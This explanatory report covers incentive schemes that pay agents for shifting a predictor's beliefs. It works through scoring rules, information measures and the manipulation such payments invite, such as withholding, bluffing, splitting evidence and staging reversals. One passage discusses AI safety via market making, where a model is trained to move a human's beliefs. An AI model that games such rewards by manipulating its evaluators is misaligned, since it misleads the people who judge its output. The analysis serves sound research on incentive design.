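# Rewarding agents for shifting a predictor's beliefs and the manipulation it invites

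## Predictors, beliefs and ways to pay for changing them

Paying for belief change is a way of buying information. An agent has information that a predictor lacks. The agent sends a message or takes an action, and its pay depends on how far the predictor's probabilities then move. The predictor may be a person, a market whose price serves as a probability, or a machine-learning model. Economists study such payments as contracts with experts, and statisticians have worked since the 1950s on how to pay forecasters. Machine-learning researchers reward programs for reaching observations that change a model's predictions.

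Suppose an oil company hires a geologist to advise it on a drilling site. The company cannot check the geologist's reasoning, and a flat fee gives the geologist no reason to find anything out. But the company can observe its own opinion before and after the advice, and if the advice changed that opinion, it presumably contained some information. If the company pays for such changes, however, the geologist can also earn money by changing its opinion with a false report, and may earn more from a true report by delivering it late or in pieces. The seriousness of these problems depends mostly on the settlement, the quantity from which the buyer finally computes the payment. The settlement can be the predictor's own later belief, the real outcome, or another agent's report.

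### Bayes' rule and the constant expected posterior

Suppose the company gives the site a 20% chance of holding oil. This is its prior. The geologist runs a seismic test that comes back positive at 80% of sites with oil and at 20% of dry sites. The result is a signal, a piece of private information whose value depends, here partly by chance, on the true state. Of 100 such sites, 20 hold oil and 16 of those test positive; 80 are dry and 16 of those test positive too. A positive result therefore leaves the chance of oil at 16 in 32, or 50%. The other 68 sites test negative, and 4 of them hold oil, which is about 6%. These two figures are the possible posteriors. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols:

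P(oil | positive) = P(positive | oil) × P(oil) / P(positive) = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.32 = 0.5

Before the test, the company has a 0.32 chance of ending up 50% confident of oil and a 0.68 chance of ending up about 6% confident. The confidence it should expect to have afterwards is therefore 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.059 = 0.2, which equals the prior. This holds for any signal, because the chance of oil is the sum of the chance of oil with a positive test and the chance of oil with a negative one. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* concludes that no plan for gathering evidence can be expected to raise confidence in a chosen proposition. A likely small move one way has to balance an unlikely large move the other way. Here a 32% chance of gaining 30 points offsets a 68% chance of losing 14. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives the intuition that thinking about the results one might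 see adds no information, so it shouldn't change the prior.

The average above uses the company's probabilities, so an agent who knows more than the predictor may expect a different average. A geologist who already knows that the site holds oil expects the test to take the company to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 6%, or about 41%. *Information Validates the Prior* proves a general version for two Bayesians, Anne and Bob, who start from different priors. Under certain ordering conditions, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's average estimate closer to her own. So an informed agent can often foresee that honest evidence will move the predictor toward what the agent already believes. The balance of gains and losses also depends on the predictor knowing how the evidence was produced. It fails if the geologist runs several tests and shows only the positive ones, and the company treats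 each as an ordinary test.

Beliefs are still expected to move, even though their expected change is zero. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement by the sum of squared changes in belief, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. In their example, an observer watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both land heads. The belief starts at 1/4. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and the second toss moves it to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4. Any other process that starts from the same prior and ends in certainty has the same average.

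Real predictors obey this only roughly. Augenblick and Rabin examined the forecasts that more than three thousand people gave on nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved on average 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement came close to matching the reduction in uncertainty after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. A buyer who pays for changes in an overreacting predictor's beliefs is therefore paying for some movement that carries no information.

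### Proper scoring rules

A buyer who cannot check an expert's knowledge can wait for the outcome and pay by a scoring rule, which depends on both the probability the expert stated and what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and to McCarthy, who in 1956 first stated the modern condition clearly. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster maximises the expected score by issuing the distribution from which the outcome comes, and as strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

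Some sensible-looking payments reward dishonest reports. *How to show a probabilistic model is better* (2015) mentions the naive rule, which pays the expert the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Suppose she believes that rain has a 70% chance and reports a probability r. Her expected pay is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, which rises with r. She therefore expects to earn more by claiming that rain is certain (0.70) than by reporting her true belief (0.58).

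The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Let p be the forecaster's true probabilities and q the ones she reports, with sums running over the possible outcomes. Her expected pay is Σ p ln q, and if she tells the truth it is Σ p ln p. What she gains by lying is the difference:

Σ p ln q − Σ p ln p = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The first inequality holds because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. So reporting any q other than her true belief p lowers her expected score.

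Brier's quadratic rule deducts the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome from the forecaster's payment, where the outcome is 1 or 0. For a true probability p and a report r, the expected deduction is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when r = p. The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most at the extremes. The largest possible deduction under the quadratic rule is 1, whereas the loss under the logarithmic rule is unlimited if the forecaster gives zero probability to an event that then occurs. Much of the recent literature writes both rules as penalties, so a low score is good, but in this report a high payment is good.

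Both proofs take for granted that the forecaster cares only about this payment and cannot influence the outcome.

### Entropy, information gain and surprise

A buyer who does not want to wait for the outcome needs a measure that uses only the probabilities. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and for a yes-or-no question it peaks at 1 bit at even odds. The company's prior of 20% has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Entropy is also the loss an honest forecaster expects under the logarithmic rule.

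Information gain measures the change from prior to posterior. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

information gain = Σ posterior × log(posterior / prior)

The company's information gain is 0.32 bits after a positive test and 0.12 bits after a negative one. The gain is positive even though a positive test leaves the company less certain, raising the entropy from 0.72 bits to 1. The reduction in entropy and the information gain can differ like this for a single result, but averaged over the two results, both are 0.18 bits. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) show that the two measures agree on average for any signal when they come from the same decision problem, which is part of what they mean by a valid measure of information.

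The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it beforehand. The company gave a positive test a probability of 32%, so its surprise is 1.64 bits, while the information it adds about the oil is only 0.32 bits. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits surprise into the information gain about the hidden state and the uncertainty about the observation that remains even when the state is known. For the company, that remaining uncertainty is 1.32 bits and comes from the unreliability of the test.

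A more surprising coin toss can produce less information gain. An observer who is sure that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, so every toss brings 1 bit of surprise. The information gain is zero because the observer's beliefs about the coin do not change. Now suppose the observer thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Heads then has a probability of 75% and brings only 0.42 bits of surprise when it comes up. But it raises the probability that the coin is two-headed from one half to two thirds, an information gain of 0.08 bits.

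The contrast depends on which question the probabilities are about. Someone who wants to know only how this particular toss landed learns 1 bit by looking. A buyer who pays for information gain has to choose the question first. In the coin example, the question is what sort of coin it is.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, make the same point with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely. Each throw lands somewhere improbable without adding to anyone's knowledge of the board. They also find a fault in information gain. As data accumulate, each new observation shifts the posterior less, so a rare and important anomaly may register as almost no gain. The neuroscientist Itti and the computer scientist Baldi used the name "Bayesian surprise" for information gain as defined here, and *Novelty or Surprise?* records that they called its unit the "wow".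 Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 definitions of surprise, and they too separate those that measure a failed prediction from those that measure a change of belief.

### What settles the payment

The company could pay the geologist the information gain as soon as it has revised its opinion. Or it could wait, drill, and pay the change in its own logarithmic score. If the report took the company from 20% to 50%, that change is a gain of 1.32 bits when there is oil and a loss of 0.68 bits when the site is dry. At even odds this averages 0.32 bits, which is the information gain. So when the posterior is right, the two contracts cost the same on average. They come apart when the geologist lies. Suppose the test was negative and the company takes whatever the geologist reports at face value:

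| The geologist's report | Pay from the company's new belief | Expected pay from drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (true) | 0.12 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Positive (false) | 0.32 bits | −0.56 bits |

When payment depends on the predictor's later belief, the lie nearly triples the geologist's pay. A company that expects this will stop believing positive reports, but then it gets nothing for its money. The scheme is still attractive when there will never be an outcome to check the belief against. *AI safety via market making*, a proposal for training AI systems, has one model predict what a human will think at the end of a procedure and trains another to produce text that moves the human as far as possible from that prediction. Success is measured only by the human's belief. Sometimes the buyer can limit the damage by requiring evidence that nobody can forge. In the model of *Brave New Data* (2026),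 the agent can withhold hard evidence but cannot fabricate it, which rules out the false report in the table but still leaves the agent tempted to stay silent.

Paying the predictor according to the real outcome makes the same lie costly. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) gives a simple case, in which an offer to expand capacity charges a manager one unit if demand turns out low and nothing if it turns out high. The offer costs the same as a fixed charge of one half to a manager who thinks the two equally likely, but less to a more optimistic one, so the choice of offer reveals the manager's belief. This works only if the outcome is observed, and the decision often prevents that. If the geologist reports a negative test and the company walks away, nobody learns whether there was oil.

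Peer prediction settles an agent's payment using another agent's report, so it requires neither trust in the first agent nor an observed outcome. Suppose a second geologist runs a separate test of the same accuracy, with independent errors. The second test has a 50% chance of being positive if the first was positive, and a 24% chance if the first was negative. The company can convert the first geologist's report into the matching forecast and score that forecast against the second geologist's report. *Water from Two Rocks* (2018) defines scoring rules of this form, in which a signal replaces the outcome. If the second geologist reports honestly, the first does best to report honestly too. But if the second always reports a positive test, the first does best to do the same, and the company learns nothing from either.

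Under any of these settlements, the buyer may pay once or many times. A single payment compares the belief at the start with the belief at the end. Repeated payments reward every step, so the total can depend on the path the belief takes. In the two-coin example, heads followed by tails takes the belief from 25% to 50% to zero. If the buyer pays the squared change in belief, a single payment at the end is 1/16, while payments at each step total 5/16. Telescoping payments avoid this difference. Each payment equals the new score minus the old one, so the intermediate scores cancel and the total depends only on the first and last beliefs. Market scoring rules pay traders this way for revising a shared forecast one after another. However, when several agents take turns, each is paid only for its own steps and may gain by choosing when to speak.

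### Four kinds of manipulation

Withholding means keeping back or delaying true information because it will earn more later, as when the geologist delays reporting a finished test until the company's opinion has drifted further from the result. Bluffing means reporting against one's own information to profit from the errors this causes. For example, a trader might push a price the wrong way and then profit from correcting it. Noise injection means adding randomness to a message, an observation or the world because the reward responds to it. A program rewarded for surprise could do this by repeatedly tossing coins. Manufacturing uncertainty means creating or prolonging a doubt to earn the reward for removing it, as when a consultant makes a client doubt a settled question and then charges for the answer.

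## Paying by the size of the belief change

Katja Grace's short post *How to buy a truth from a liar* describes a buyer who has a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow some plan, and knows an expert with a lot of relevant evidence. The buyer can verify each piece of evidence but can't tell what the expert has left out, so the expert can probably make a case for either answer by choosing what to show. Grace proposes that the buyer pay the expert each time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. The buyer is also the predictor here, and their own later belief determines the payment.

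### Why the last belief should be right

Suppose the period ends with the buyer holding the wrong answer, meaning that the expert's full evidence would lead the buyer to the other one. The expert could earn one more payment by handing over the rest of the evidence, so an expert who wants money would not stop there. The expert's best plan therefore leaves the buyer with the answer that all the evidence supports. The buyer may not have seen all of it by then, because the expert earns nothing for evidence that would not change the answer.

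This depends on several assumptions. The buyer must be able to reject forgeries, since otherwise the expert could finish with a forged document that moves the buyer to the wrong answer. The payment must outweigh whatever else the expert wants. A geologist with a stake in the drilling firm may forgo a small last payment. And the complete evidence must lead the buyer to the same answer in whatever order it arrives. Grace thinks the buyer only needs some chance of changing their mind on seeing everything. That chance does preserve the expert's reason to hand over the rest, but a buyer who responds to it only half the time will keep the wrong answer the other half. "Right" also means only right given what the expert knows.

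The buyer can also cheat, by privately accepting the evidence but never admitting to a change of mind. Grace's remedy is for the buyer to commit in advance to act on their official belief if the period ends without further evidence. A buyer who pretends to still oppose a good plan then has to drop it. If no action depends on the belief, the buyer can commit to a bet instead. Grace adds that the scheme should work even for questions about what one ought to do, and that the expert would not need to share or understand the buyer's values.

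In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried something similar. It put the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control of artificial general intelligence at 15%, if someone develops such a system by 2070. It offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. Entrants might doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars in the area would admit a mistake, so the organisers planned a panel of independent forecasters who could recommend a prize when the fund had refused one. If one person's research led to several updates, the fund could choose to pay only the largest prize rather than the sum. FTX then filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the contest, wrote that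 payment had become very unlikely. The contest therefore gives little evidence about how well such prizes work.

### Splitting the evidence

Grace's argument concerns only where the buyer's belief ends up. The belief can move any number of times on the way, and the expert is paid for every move. Evan Hubinger reports in *AI safety via market making* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered Grace's proposal and eventually judged it untenable for this reason. A liar who plans ahead earns most by splitting the information into arbitrarily small pieces.

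A fixed sum per change of mind is very easy to exploit in this way. Suppose the buyer gives "yes" a probability of 49% and changes sides whenever the probability crosses 50%. An expert who discloses everything at once has a 49% chance of causing one change, and so expects 0.49 payments. But suppose the expert can find a piece of evidence that will take the buyer either to 51% or to 0. The chance of reaching 51% is 49/51, about 96%, because the average has to stay at 49%. From there, another piece takes the buyer either back to 49% or up to 100%, again with a 96% chance of crossing 50%. An expert who continues like this expects 24.5 payments, 50 times as many as from disclosing everything at once, and the buyer ends up with the same correct answer.

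Paying by the size of the change would make a move of two points earn very little, but an expert could still earn more by disclosing evidence in stages. Suppose a buyer starts with a belief of 50% and pays 0.01 units per percentage point of change in either direction. Disclosing all the evidence at once takes the belief to 0% or 100% and earns 0.5. If the expert instead starts with evidence that takes the belief to 25% or 75%, that step earns 0.25. From 75%, the remaining evidence takes the belief to 100% with probability 0.75 and to 0% with probability 0.25, which earns 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 on average. The average is the same from 25%. The expected total is 0.625, a quarter more than for disclosing everything at once.

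The expert earns even more by taking smaller steps. Augenblick and Rabin's result implies that the squared changes on the way from 50% to certainty add up to 0.25 on average. If every step has size d, each contributes d², so the expert needs 0.25/d² steps on average. The expert earns d per step, for an average total of 0.25/d. With d = 0.01 that is 25, or 50 times the pay for full disclosure. The discussion under *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a post about how often a forecaster's probability should move, uses the same relation, in which the number of updates is inversely proportional to the square of their size.

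| How the expert discloses | Expected number of disclosures | Pay by absolute distance | Pay by squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First to 25% or 75%, then the rest | 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| In steps of 10 points | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| In steps of 1 point | 2,500 | 25 | 0.25 |

The buyer can limit the damage by paying on fixed dates, each time only for the change since the previous date. *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2012) shows that the expected total absolute movement over k steps is at most a constant times the square root of k. For a buyer who starts at 50%, expected pay is at most half the square root of k. Expected pay could therefore reach up to 3.6 units with weekly payments over a year, compared with 0.5 for a single payment at the end.

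Evidence often comes in pieces already, so an expert needs no ingenuity to split it. A commenter on Hubinger's post imagines a judge who is estimating how many of a large number of coins landed heads and counts each unseen coin as half a head. Each coin the expert reveals moves the estimate by half a head. With 100 coins, payment by absolute distance comes to 50 if the expert reveals them one at a time. If the expert reveals them all together, it averages only about 4, because the heads and tails mostly cancel. Payment by squared distance averages 25 either way.

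Hubinger answers Christiano by requiring a myopic agent, which maximises the payment for its present step and so has no reason to save anything for later. The last column of the table suggests another answer, which is to change the measure of distance without requiring the expert to be myopic.

### Which measures have this property

Frankel and Kamenica show that squared distance belongs to a large family of measures, and characterise the whole family. They start with a decision problem, which is a set of actions with a payoff for each action in each state of the world. News that moves the buyer from prior q to posterior p may change the buyer's best action. The value of that news is the expected payoff of the new best action minus that of the old one, with both expectations taken at p. It is the most the buyer could have paid for the news without regretting the purchase.

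Suppose the oil company from the earlier example gains $6 million by drilling a site with oil and loses $4 million by drilling a dry one. Drilling is then worthwhile if the probability of oil is above 40%. The company's prior is 20%, so it wouldn't drill without a test. A positive test raises the probability to 50%, where drilling has an expected profit of $1 million, so the result is worth $1 million. A negative test lowers the probability to 6% and is worth nothing, because the company wouldn't have drilled anyway. The test has a 32% chance of being positive, so its average value is $320,000.

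A measure of information is valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. It's hard to test a formula against every possible decision problem, so Frankel and Kamenica give three conditions that a measure d(p, q) has to meet:

- **Null-information:** news that leaves the belief unchanged contains no information, so d(q, q) = 0.
- **Positivity:** no piece of news contains a negative amount of information, so d(p, q) ≥ 0.
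- **Order-invariance:** for any prior and any two signals, the expected total is the same whichever signal the buyer sees first.

In symbols, let q be the prior, q_A the belief after signal A, q_B the belief after signal B and q_AB the belief after both. Order-invariance requires

E[d(q_A, q) + d(q_AB, q_A)] = E[d(q_B, q) + d(q_AB, q_B)]

Their Theorem 1 states that a measure is valid if and only if it satisfies all three conditions.

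Reduction in entropy fails positivity because a positive test can leave the oil company less certain than before. Absolute distance meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the expert's pay depends on the order in which the buyer sees the evidence. Let A be partial evidence that moves the belief from 50% to 25% or 75%, and let B settle the question. If the buyer sees B first, the expert earns 0.5 and A adds nothing. If the buyer sees A first, the expert earns a total of 0.625 on average.

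Order-invariance also prevents an agent from earning more on average by splitting a disclosure. Suppose one signal is a complete file and the other is a page from it. A buyer who reads the file first learns nothing from the page, while a buyer who reads the page first gets the same information in two stages. Both orders must earn the same on average, so disclosing in two stages earns the same as disclosing everything at once. Frankel and Kamenica call this combination-invariance and prove that it is equivalent to null-information and order-invariance together.

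The drilling example also shows how to fix Grace's payment for changes of mind. When a buyer has two actions and switches at some cut-off probability, the value of a switch is proportional to how far the new belief lies beyond the cut-off. If the buyer pays that distance for each crossing of 50%, a move between 49% and 51% earns only 0.01. The expert who earned 24.5 payments under Grace's rule now expects 24.5 × 0.01 = 0.245. Full disclosure has the same expected payment, because it has a 49% chance of moving the belief from 49% to 100%, which is 0.5 past the cut-off, and 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245.

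### Deriving the payment from a measure of uncertainty

Each valid measure of information has a matching measure of uncertainty. In a decision problem, the cost of uncertainty is the payoff the buyer would expect if it could learn the truth before acting, minus the payoff it expects from acting on its present belief. The oil company's cost at a belief of 20% is $1.2 million, because perfect knowledge would give it a one-in-five chance of a $6 million profit. The test lowers this cost to $880,000, averaged over its two results. The $320,000 reduction equals the average value of the news.

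Frankel and Kamenica's Theorem 2 says that a function H can be such a cost whenever it is zero at certainty and concave, which means that its graph never bends upward. Theorem 3 gives the measure of information that goes with it:

d(p, q) = H(q) − H(p) + ∇H(q) · (p − q)

Here ∇H(q) is the slope of H at the prior q. This expression is the Bregman divergence of H. On a graph, the payment is the vertical gap, measured at the posterior p, between the curve and its tangent at q. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so the payment is never negative.

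Squared distance comes from H(q) = q(1 − q), whose slope is 1 − 2q:

d(p, q) = q(1 − q) − p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(p − q) = (p − q)²

If H is entropy, the same formula produces information gain.

The formula works because a Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior. The average of p − q is therefore zero, so the slope term vanishes from the expected payment, leaving the expected drop in H. Over several disclosures, these expected drops add up to H at the start minus expected H at the end. The slope term is still needed for individual results because without it, a seller whose news raised H would owe the buyer money.

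The buyer can also use H to set a budget, because Theorem 3 shows that H(q) equals the expected payment for full disclosure from q. A buyer at 50% who pays $10,000 times the squared distance should expect to pay $2,500 for full disclosure, however finely the expert divides the evidence. If the buyer pays by absolute distance instead, the expected payment has no such limit unless the buyer restricts the number of payment dates.

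Measures of belief change are closely connected to scoring rules. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that a Bregman divergence is the amount a forecaster expects to lose by reporting an old belief instead of the current one, which is also the increase in expected score that new information brings. Frankel and Kamenica use this connection in their proof of Theorem 1. For any measure that meets the three conditions, they build a decision problem in which the buyer states a probability and receives a penalty equal to d from that probability to the truth. The buyer does best by stating their true belief, so the penalty is a proper scoring rule.

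### Why no ordinary distance will do

Frankel and Kamenica prove that no metric on beliefs is a valid measure of information. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical points, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Paying by absolute distance rewards intermediate stops because of the triangle inequality. Consider again the expert who stops at 75% on the way from 50% to certainty. With probability 0.75, the remaining evidence moves the belief to 1, and the expert earns 0.5 in total, the same as by the direct route. With probability 0.25, the belief falls to 0, and the expert earns 1, twice as much as by the direct route. Stopping is therefore profitable on average.

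Under squared distance, stopping partway earns the expert less if the belief then keeps moving in the same direction. Two steps of 0.25 earn 0.125 in total, whereas one step of 0.5 earns 0.25. If the belief reverses after the first step, the steps are 0.25 and 0.75, which earn 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625, compared with 0.25 for a single step. The expert therefore has a 75% chance of losing 0.125 by stopping and a 25% chance of gaining 0.375, so the expected gain is zero. Any valid measure that responds to every change in belief must violate the triangle inequality in this way.

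Valid measures can still reward different belief changes. Frankel and Kamenica show that for a yes-or-no question, every valid measure is a weighted sum of the cut-off payments described above. Squared distance weights all cut-offs equally. Information gain gives a cut-off r the weight 1/(r(1 − r)), which grows without limit as r approaches 0 or 1. A move from 98% to 99% therefore earns about 16 times as much under information gain as a move from 50% to 51%, though the two moves earn the same under squared distance. Information gain suits a buyer whose decisions depend on near-certainty, such as an aircraft inspector, while squared distance suits a buyer with no particular threshold in mind.

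*An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to the sale of data. It defines the value of a dataset relative to the data the buyer already has, so an archive of the *New York Times* is worth less to a company that owns comparable newspapers. In Bayesian linear regression, where the buyer estimates the coefficients of a linear formula, the value equals the information gain. In one example, a buyer wants to predict the sum of two unknown coefficients, which has an initial variance of 2. Data about the coefficients' average cut that variance to 2/17. The buyer also learns something about the coefficients from data about their difference, but the variance of the sum stays at 2.

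Ai and colleagues also find that a seller who can tailor data to each buyer can charge its full value and leave the buyer no better off. Someone who pays an expert the full value of each belief change faces the same problem. Paying a fixed fraction of that value, such as half, solves it, because a valid measure scaled down this way still meets all three conditions.

### When the seller can delay

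Frankel and Kamenica then ask which payments can ever reward a seller for delay. Their model has two periods, and one signal becomes available in each. The seller has to reveal all the information by the end of the second period but can postpone some of it in two ways. Before observing anything, the seller can choose a less informative signal for the first period and make up the difference in the second. For example, a geologist might run a crude test in the first month and put off the accurate one. The seller can also observe the first result but reveal it only with the second.

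The buyer applies the same payment function t in both periods. In the first period it pays t(p₁, q), where q is the prior and p₁ is the belief after the seller's disclosure; p₁ equals q if the seller discloses nothing. In the second period it pays t(p₂, p₁). The payment is never negative and is zero when the belief has not moved. The seller wants to maximize the expected sum of the two payments.

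Theorem 4 states that such a payment function never rewards either kind of delay if and only if it is a valid measure of information. One direction follows from the telescoping argument, since every schedule has the same expected total. The other follows from comparing two situations that involve two pieces of evidence, A and B.

1. Both pieces are available in the first month. The seller can disclose them together or hold one back. If delay is never to pay, disclosing them together must earn at least as much as disclosing them separately.
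2. A is available in the first month and B only in the second. Now prompt disclosure means disclosing them separately, and delay means holding A until B arrives. If delay is never to pay, disclosing them separately must earn at least as much as disclosing them together.

The two requirements can hold at once only if the amounts are equal, so the best the buyer can do is make the seller indifferent. A bonus for delivering A and B together would encourage promptness in the first situation, but in the second it would pay the seller to withhold A for a month. A bonus for delivering them separately would encourage promptness in the second situation, but it would pay a seller who has both to hold one back.

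Paying the cube of the absolute distance has both faults. A buyer might choose it to discourage a stream of tiny disclosures. From 50%, an expert whose evidence arrives in one-point steps earns only 0.0025 by passing each piece on, but 0.125 by saving everything for the end. An expert who has all the evidence at the start earns 0.125 by disclosing it at once, but 0.133 by first moving the belief to 25% or 75% and then disclosing the rest. Frankel and Kamenica give a quick check that would have caught this. For a smooth payment function that pays nothing when the belief does not move, order-invariance holds exactly when the second derivative with respect to the posterior does not depend on the prior. That derivative is 2 for squared distance, but 6|p − q| for the cube, which does depend on the prior.

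Any payment that removes the incentive to choose a weaker first test also removes the incentive to withhold a result, but the reverse is not true. Under absolute distance, a seller with a result never gains by withholding it, because a belief that moves in two stages moves at least as far in total as one that moves directly to the same point. But the seller does gain by planning a weak test followed by a strong one, and a buyer who checked only for withheld results would miss this.

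The theorem covers payments that depend only on the two beliefs, and a seller who doesn't care when the money arrives. A buyer who wants evidence sooner can pay a lower rate for later changes. Suppose the buyer pays the squared distance in the first month and 90% of the squared distance in the second. Before the reduction, the expected total is the same under every disclosure schedule, so delay only moves part of it into the month with the lower rate. A seller with informative evidence therefore strictly prefers to disclose it promptly. But evidence that only becomes available later also earns less, so the seller has less reason to look for it.

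### What the theorem takes for granted

Frankel and Kamenica's seller, like Grace's expert, reveals only verifiable evidence. A valid measure does not prevent false reports like the geologist's invented positive test. Requiring evidence to be verifiable excludes much ordinary advice, such as an expert's unsupported opinion.

The theorem also assumes that the seller eventually reveals everything. It covers only the timing of disclosure and doesn't protect against a seller who withholds evidence. Suppose one seismic test is positive and another of equal accuracy is negative. The two cancel, so a company that sees both together stays at 20% and pays nothing. A seller who could suppress the negative test would be paid for moving the company to 50%.

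Splitting up evidence leaves the average payment unchanged only if the predictor is Bayesian. Suppose a buyer at 50% receives evidence that should move it to 25% or 75%, but it overreacts and moves to 15% or 85%. The rest of the evidence then settles the question. The average total of the squared distances is 0.35² + 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.85² = 0.32, compared with 0.25 for full disclosure, so splitting is profitable again. If the buyer underreacts and moves only to 35% or 65%, the average is 0.22 and splitting loses money. The forecasters whom Augenblick and Rabin studied moved too much on average, so a buyer like them should expect to receive evidence in instalments.

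Silence must not count as evidence either. A company that knows a test result was due this month and hears nothing may lower its opinion of the site before the geologist has disclosed anything. The model calculates the payment as if silence left the belief at the prior, because Frankel and Kamenica want the seller's pay to depend on explicit, verifiable information. To follow this rule, a buyer whose beliefs do change after silence would have to keep two sets of beliefs, one for making decisions and one for calculating what it owes.

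Finally, the seller in the model decides what to do in the first period without knowing what the second signal will show. Order-invariance makes the totals equal only on average, so the actual totals can still differ between routes, as the payments of 0.125 and 0.625 for a stop at 75% illustrate. Grace's liar has already seen the evidence and can pick the route that pays more. Frankel and Kamenica note that requiring equal totals for every actual sequence of results would be too much to ask, because the only measure that meets this condition, along with null-information and positivity, is zero everywhere.

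## Selected evidence, reversals and false certainty

Suppose the oil company gives a site a 50% chance of holding oil, and the geologist has a better test, which comes back positive at 90% of sites with oil and at 10% of dry ones. One positive result raises the company's estimate to 90%, and a negative result after that lowers it back to 50%. The geologist runs 50 tests at a site that does hold oil, and about 45 come back positive and 5 negative. Showing all the results together would make the company practically certain of oil, and a geologist who earns the squared change in the company's estimate would receive 0.25. Instead, the geologist shows one positive result, then one negative, and keeps alternating until the negatives run out.

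### Round trips

Each pair of results moves the company's belief from 0.5 to 0.9 and back, which earns the geologist 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. This is more than the geologist would earn by showing all the results at once, even though the company's belief ends where it started. Five pairs earn 1.6. The geologist can then show the other 40 results, all positive, for a further 0.25. The total of 1.85 is more than seven times the reward for showing everything at once.

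Information gain has the same weakness. Shifting the belief away from its starting point earns 0.53 bits and shifting it back earns 0.74, because information gain rewards overturning a confident belief more than creating one. The two shifts together earn 1.27 bits, whereas full disclosure from 50% earns 1 bit. In nats, which use natural logarithms, these totals are 0.88 and 0.69.

Every result in this example is genuine, and the company eventually sees all of them, but it wrongly treats each one as the next in an ordinary series when the geologist has chosen the order. A company at 90% should expect the next result to be negative only 18% of the time, so five such reversals in a row have a probability of about one in 5,000. The equal totals that Frankel and Kamenica proved for valid measures are averages that include all the cases in which a belief at 90% keeps rising, whereas the geologist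 selects the cases in which it falls.

Needing genuine evidence limits how many times the geologist can move the company's belief away and back, because each cycle uses up a contrary result. If the company also believes unsupported statements, the geologist can repeat the cycle indefinitely without running any tests.

### Payments that cancel on the way back

Changing the distance formula will not help as long as the payment can never be negative, because only a payment of zero could give the same total on every individual path. For example, a file might contain one positive and one negative result, and a page from it might show only the positive one. A company that reads the file first stays at 50%, learns nothing more from the page and pays nothing. A company that reads the page first goes to 90%, then returns to 50% after reading the file. If both orders must cost the same, the payments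 for these two moves must add up to zero, and since neither can be negative, both must be zero. The same argument applies to any pair of beliefs.

So a buyer who pays at every step and wants round trips to earn nothing has to allow negative payments. The obvious candidate is a telescoping payment equal to the entropy before each message minus the entropy after it. If the geologist moves the company's belief from 50% to 90%, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 and the geologist earns 0.53 bits. The geologist loses the same amount by moving the belief back, so the round trip earns nothing.

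This creates a new reason to hide evidence. With the original test, which was right 80% of the time, a positive result raised the company's estimate from 20% to 50% and its entropy by 0.28 bits. Under the telescoping payment, the geologist would owe 0.28 bits for reporting that result, even though it may be the most useful news for the company. A negative result earns 0.40 bits. A geologist who reports both kinds of result expects to earn 0.18 bits, while one who withholds positive results expects 0.27, provided the company stays at 20% when it hears nothing.

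The payment also rewards confident error. Suppose the geologist has six results from the original test, three positive and three negative. Taken together they cancel, and the company should stay at 20%. The table gives the geologist's pay if the company takes whatever it sees at face value:

| What the geologist shows | Company's belief | Pay by fall in entropy | Pay by information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
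| All six results together | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the three negatives | 0.4% | 0.69 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Only the three positives | 94% | 0.40 bits | 1.88 bits |
| The three positives, then the three negatives | 94%, then 20% | 0 | 4.45 bits |

Under the entropy payment, a dishonest geologist earns the most by showing the negatives and strengthening the opinion the company already leans towards. Under the information gain payment, the geologist earns more by overturning that opinion, and the most by overturning it and then restoring it.

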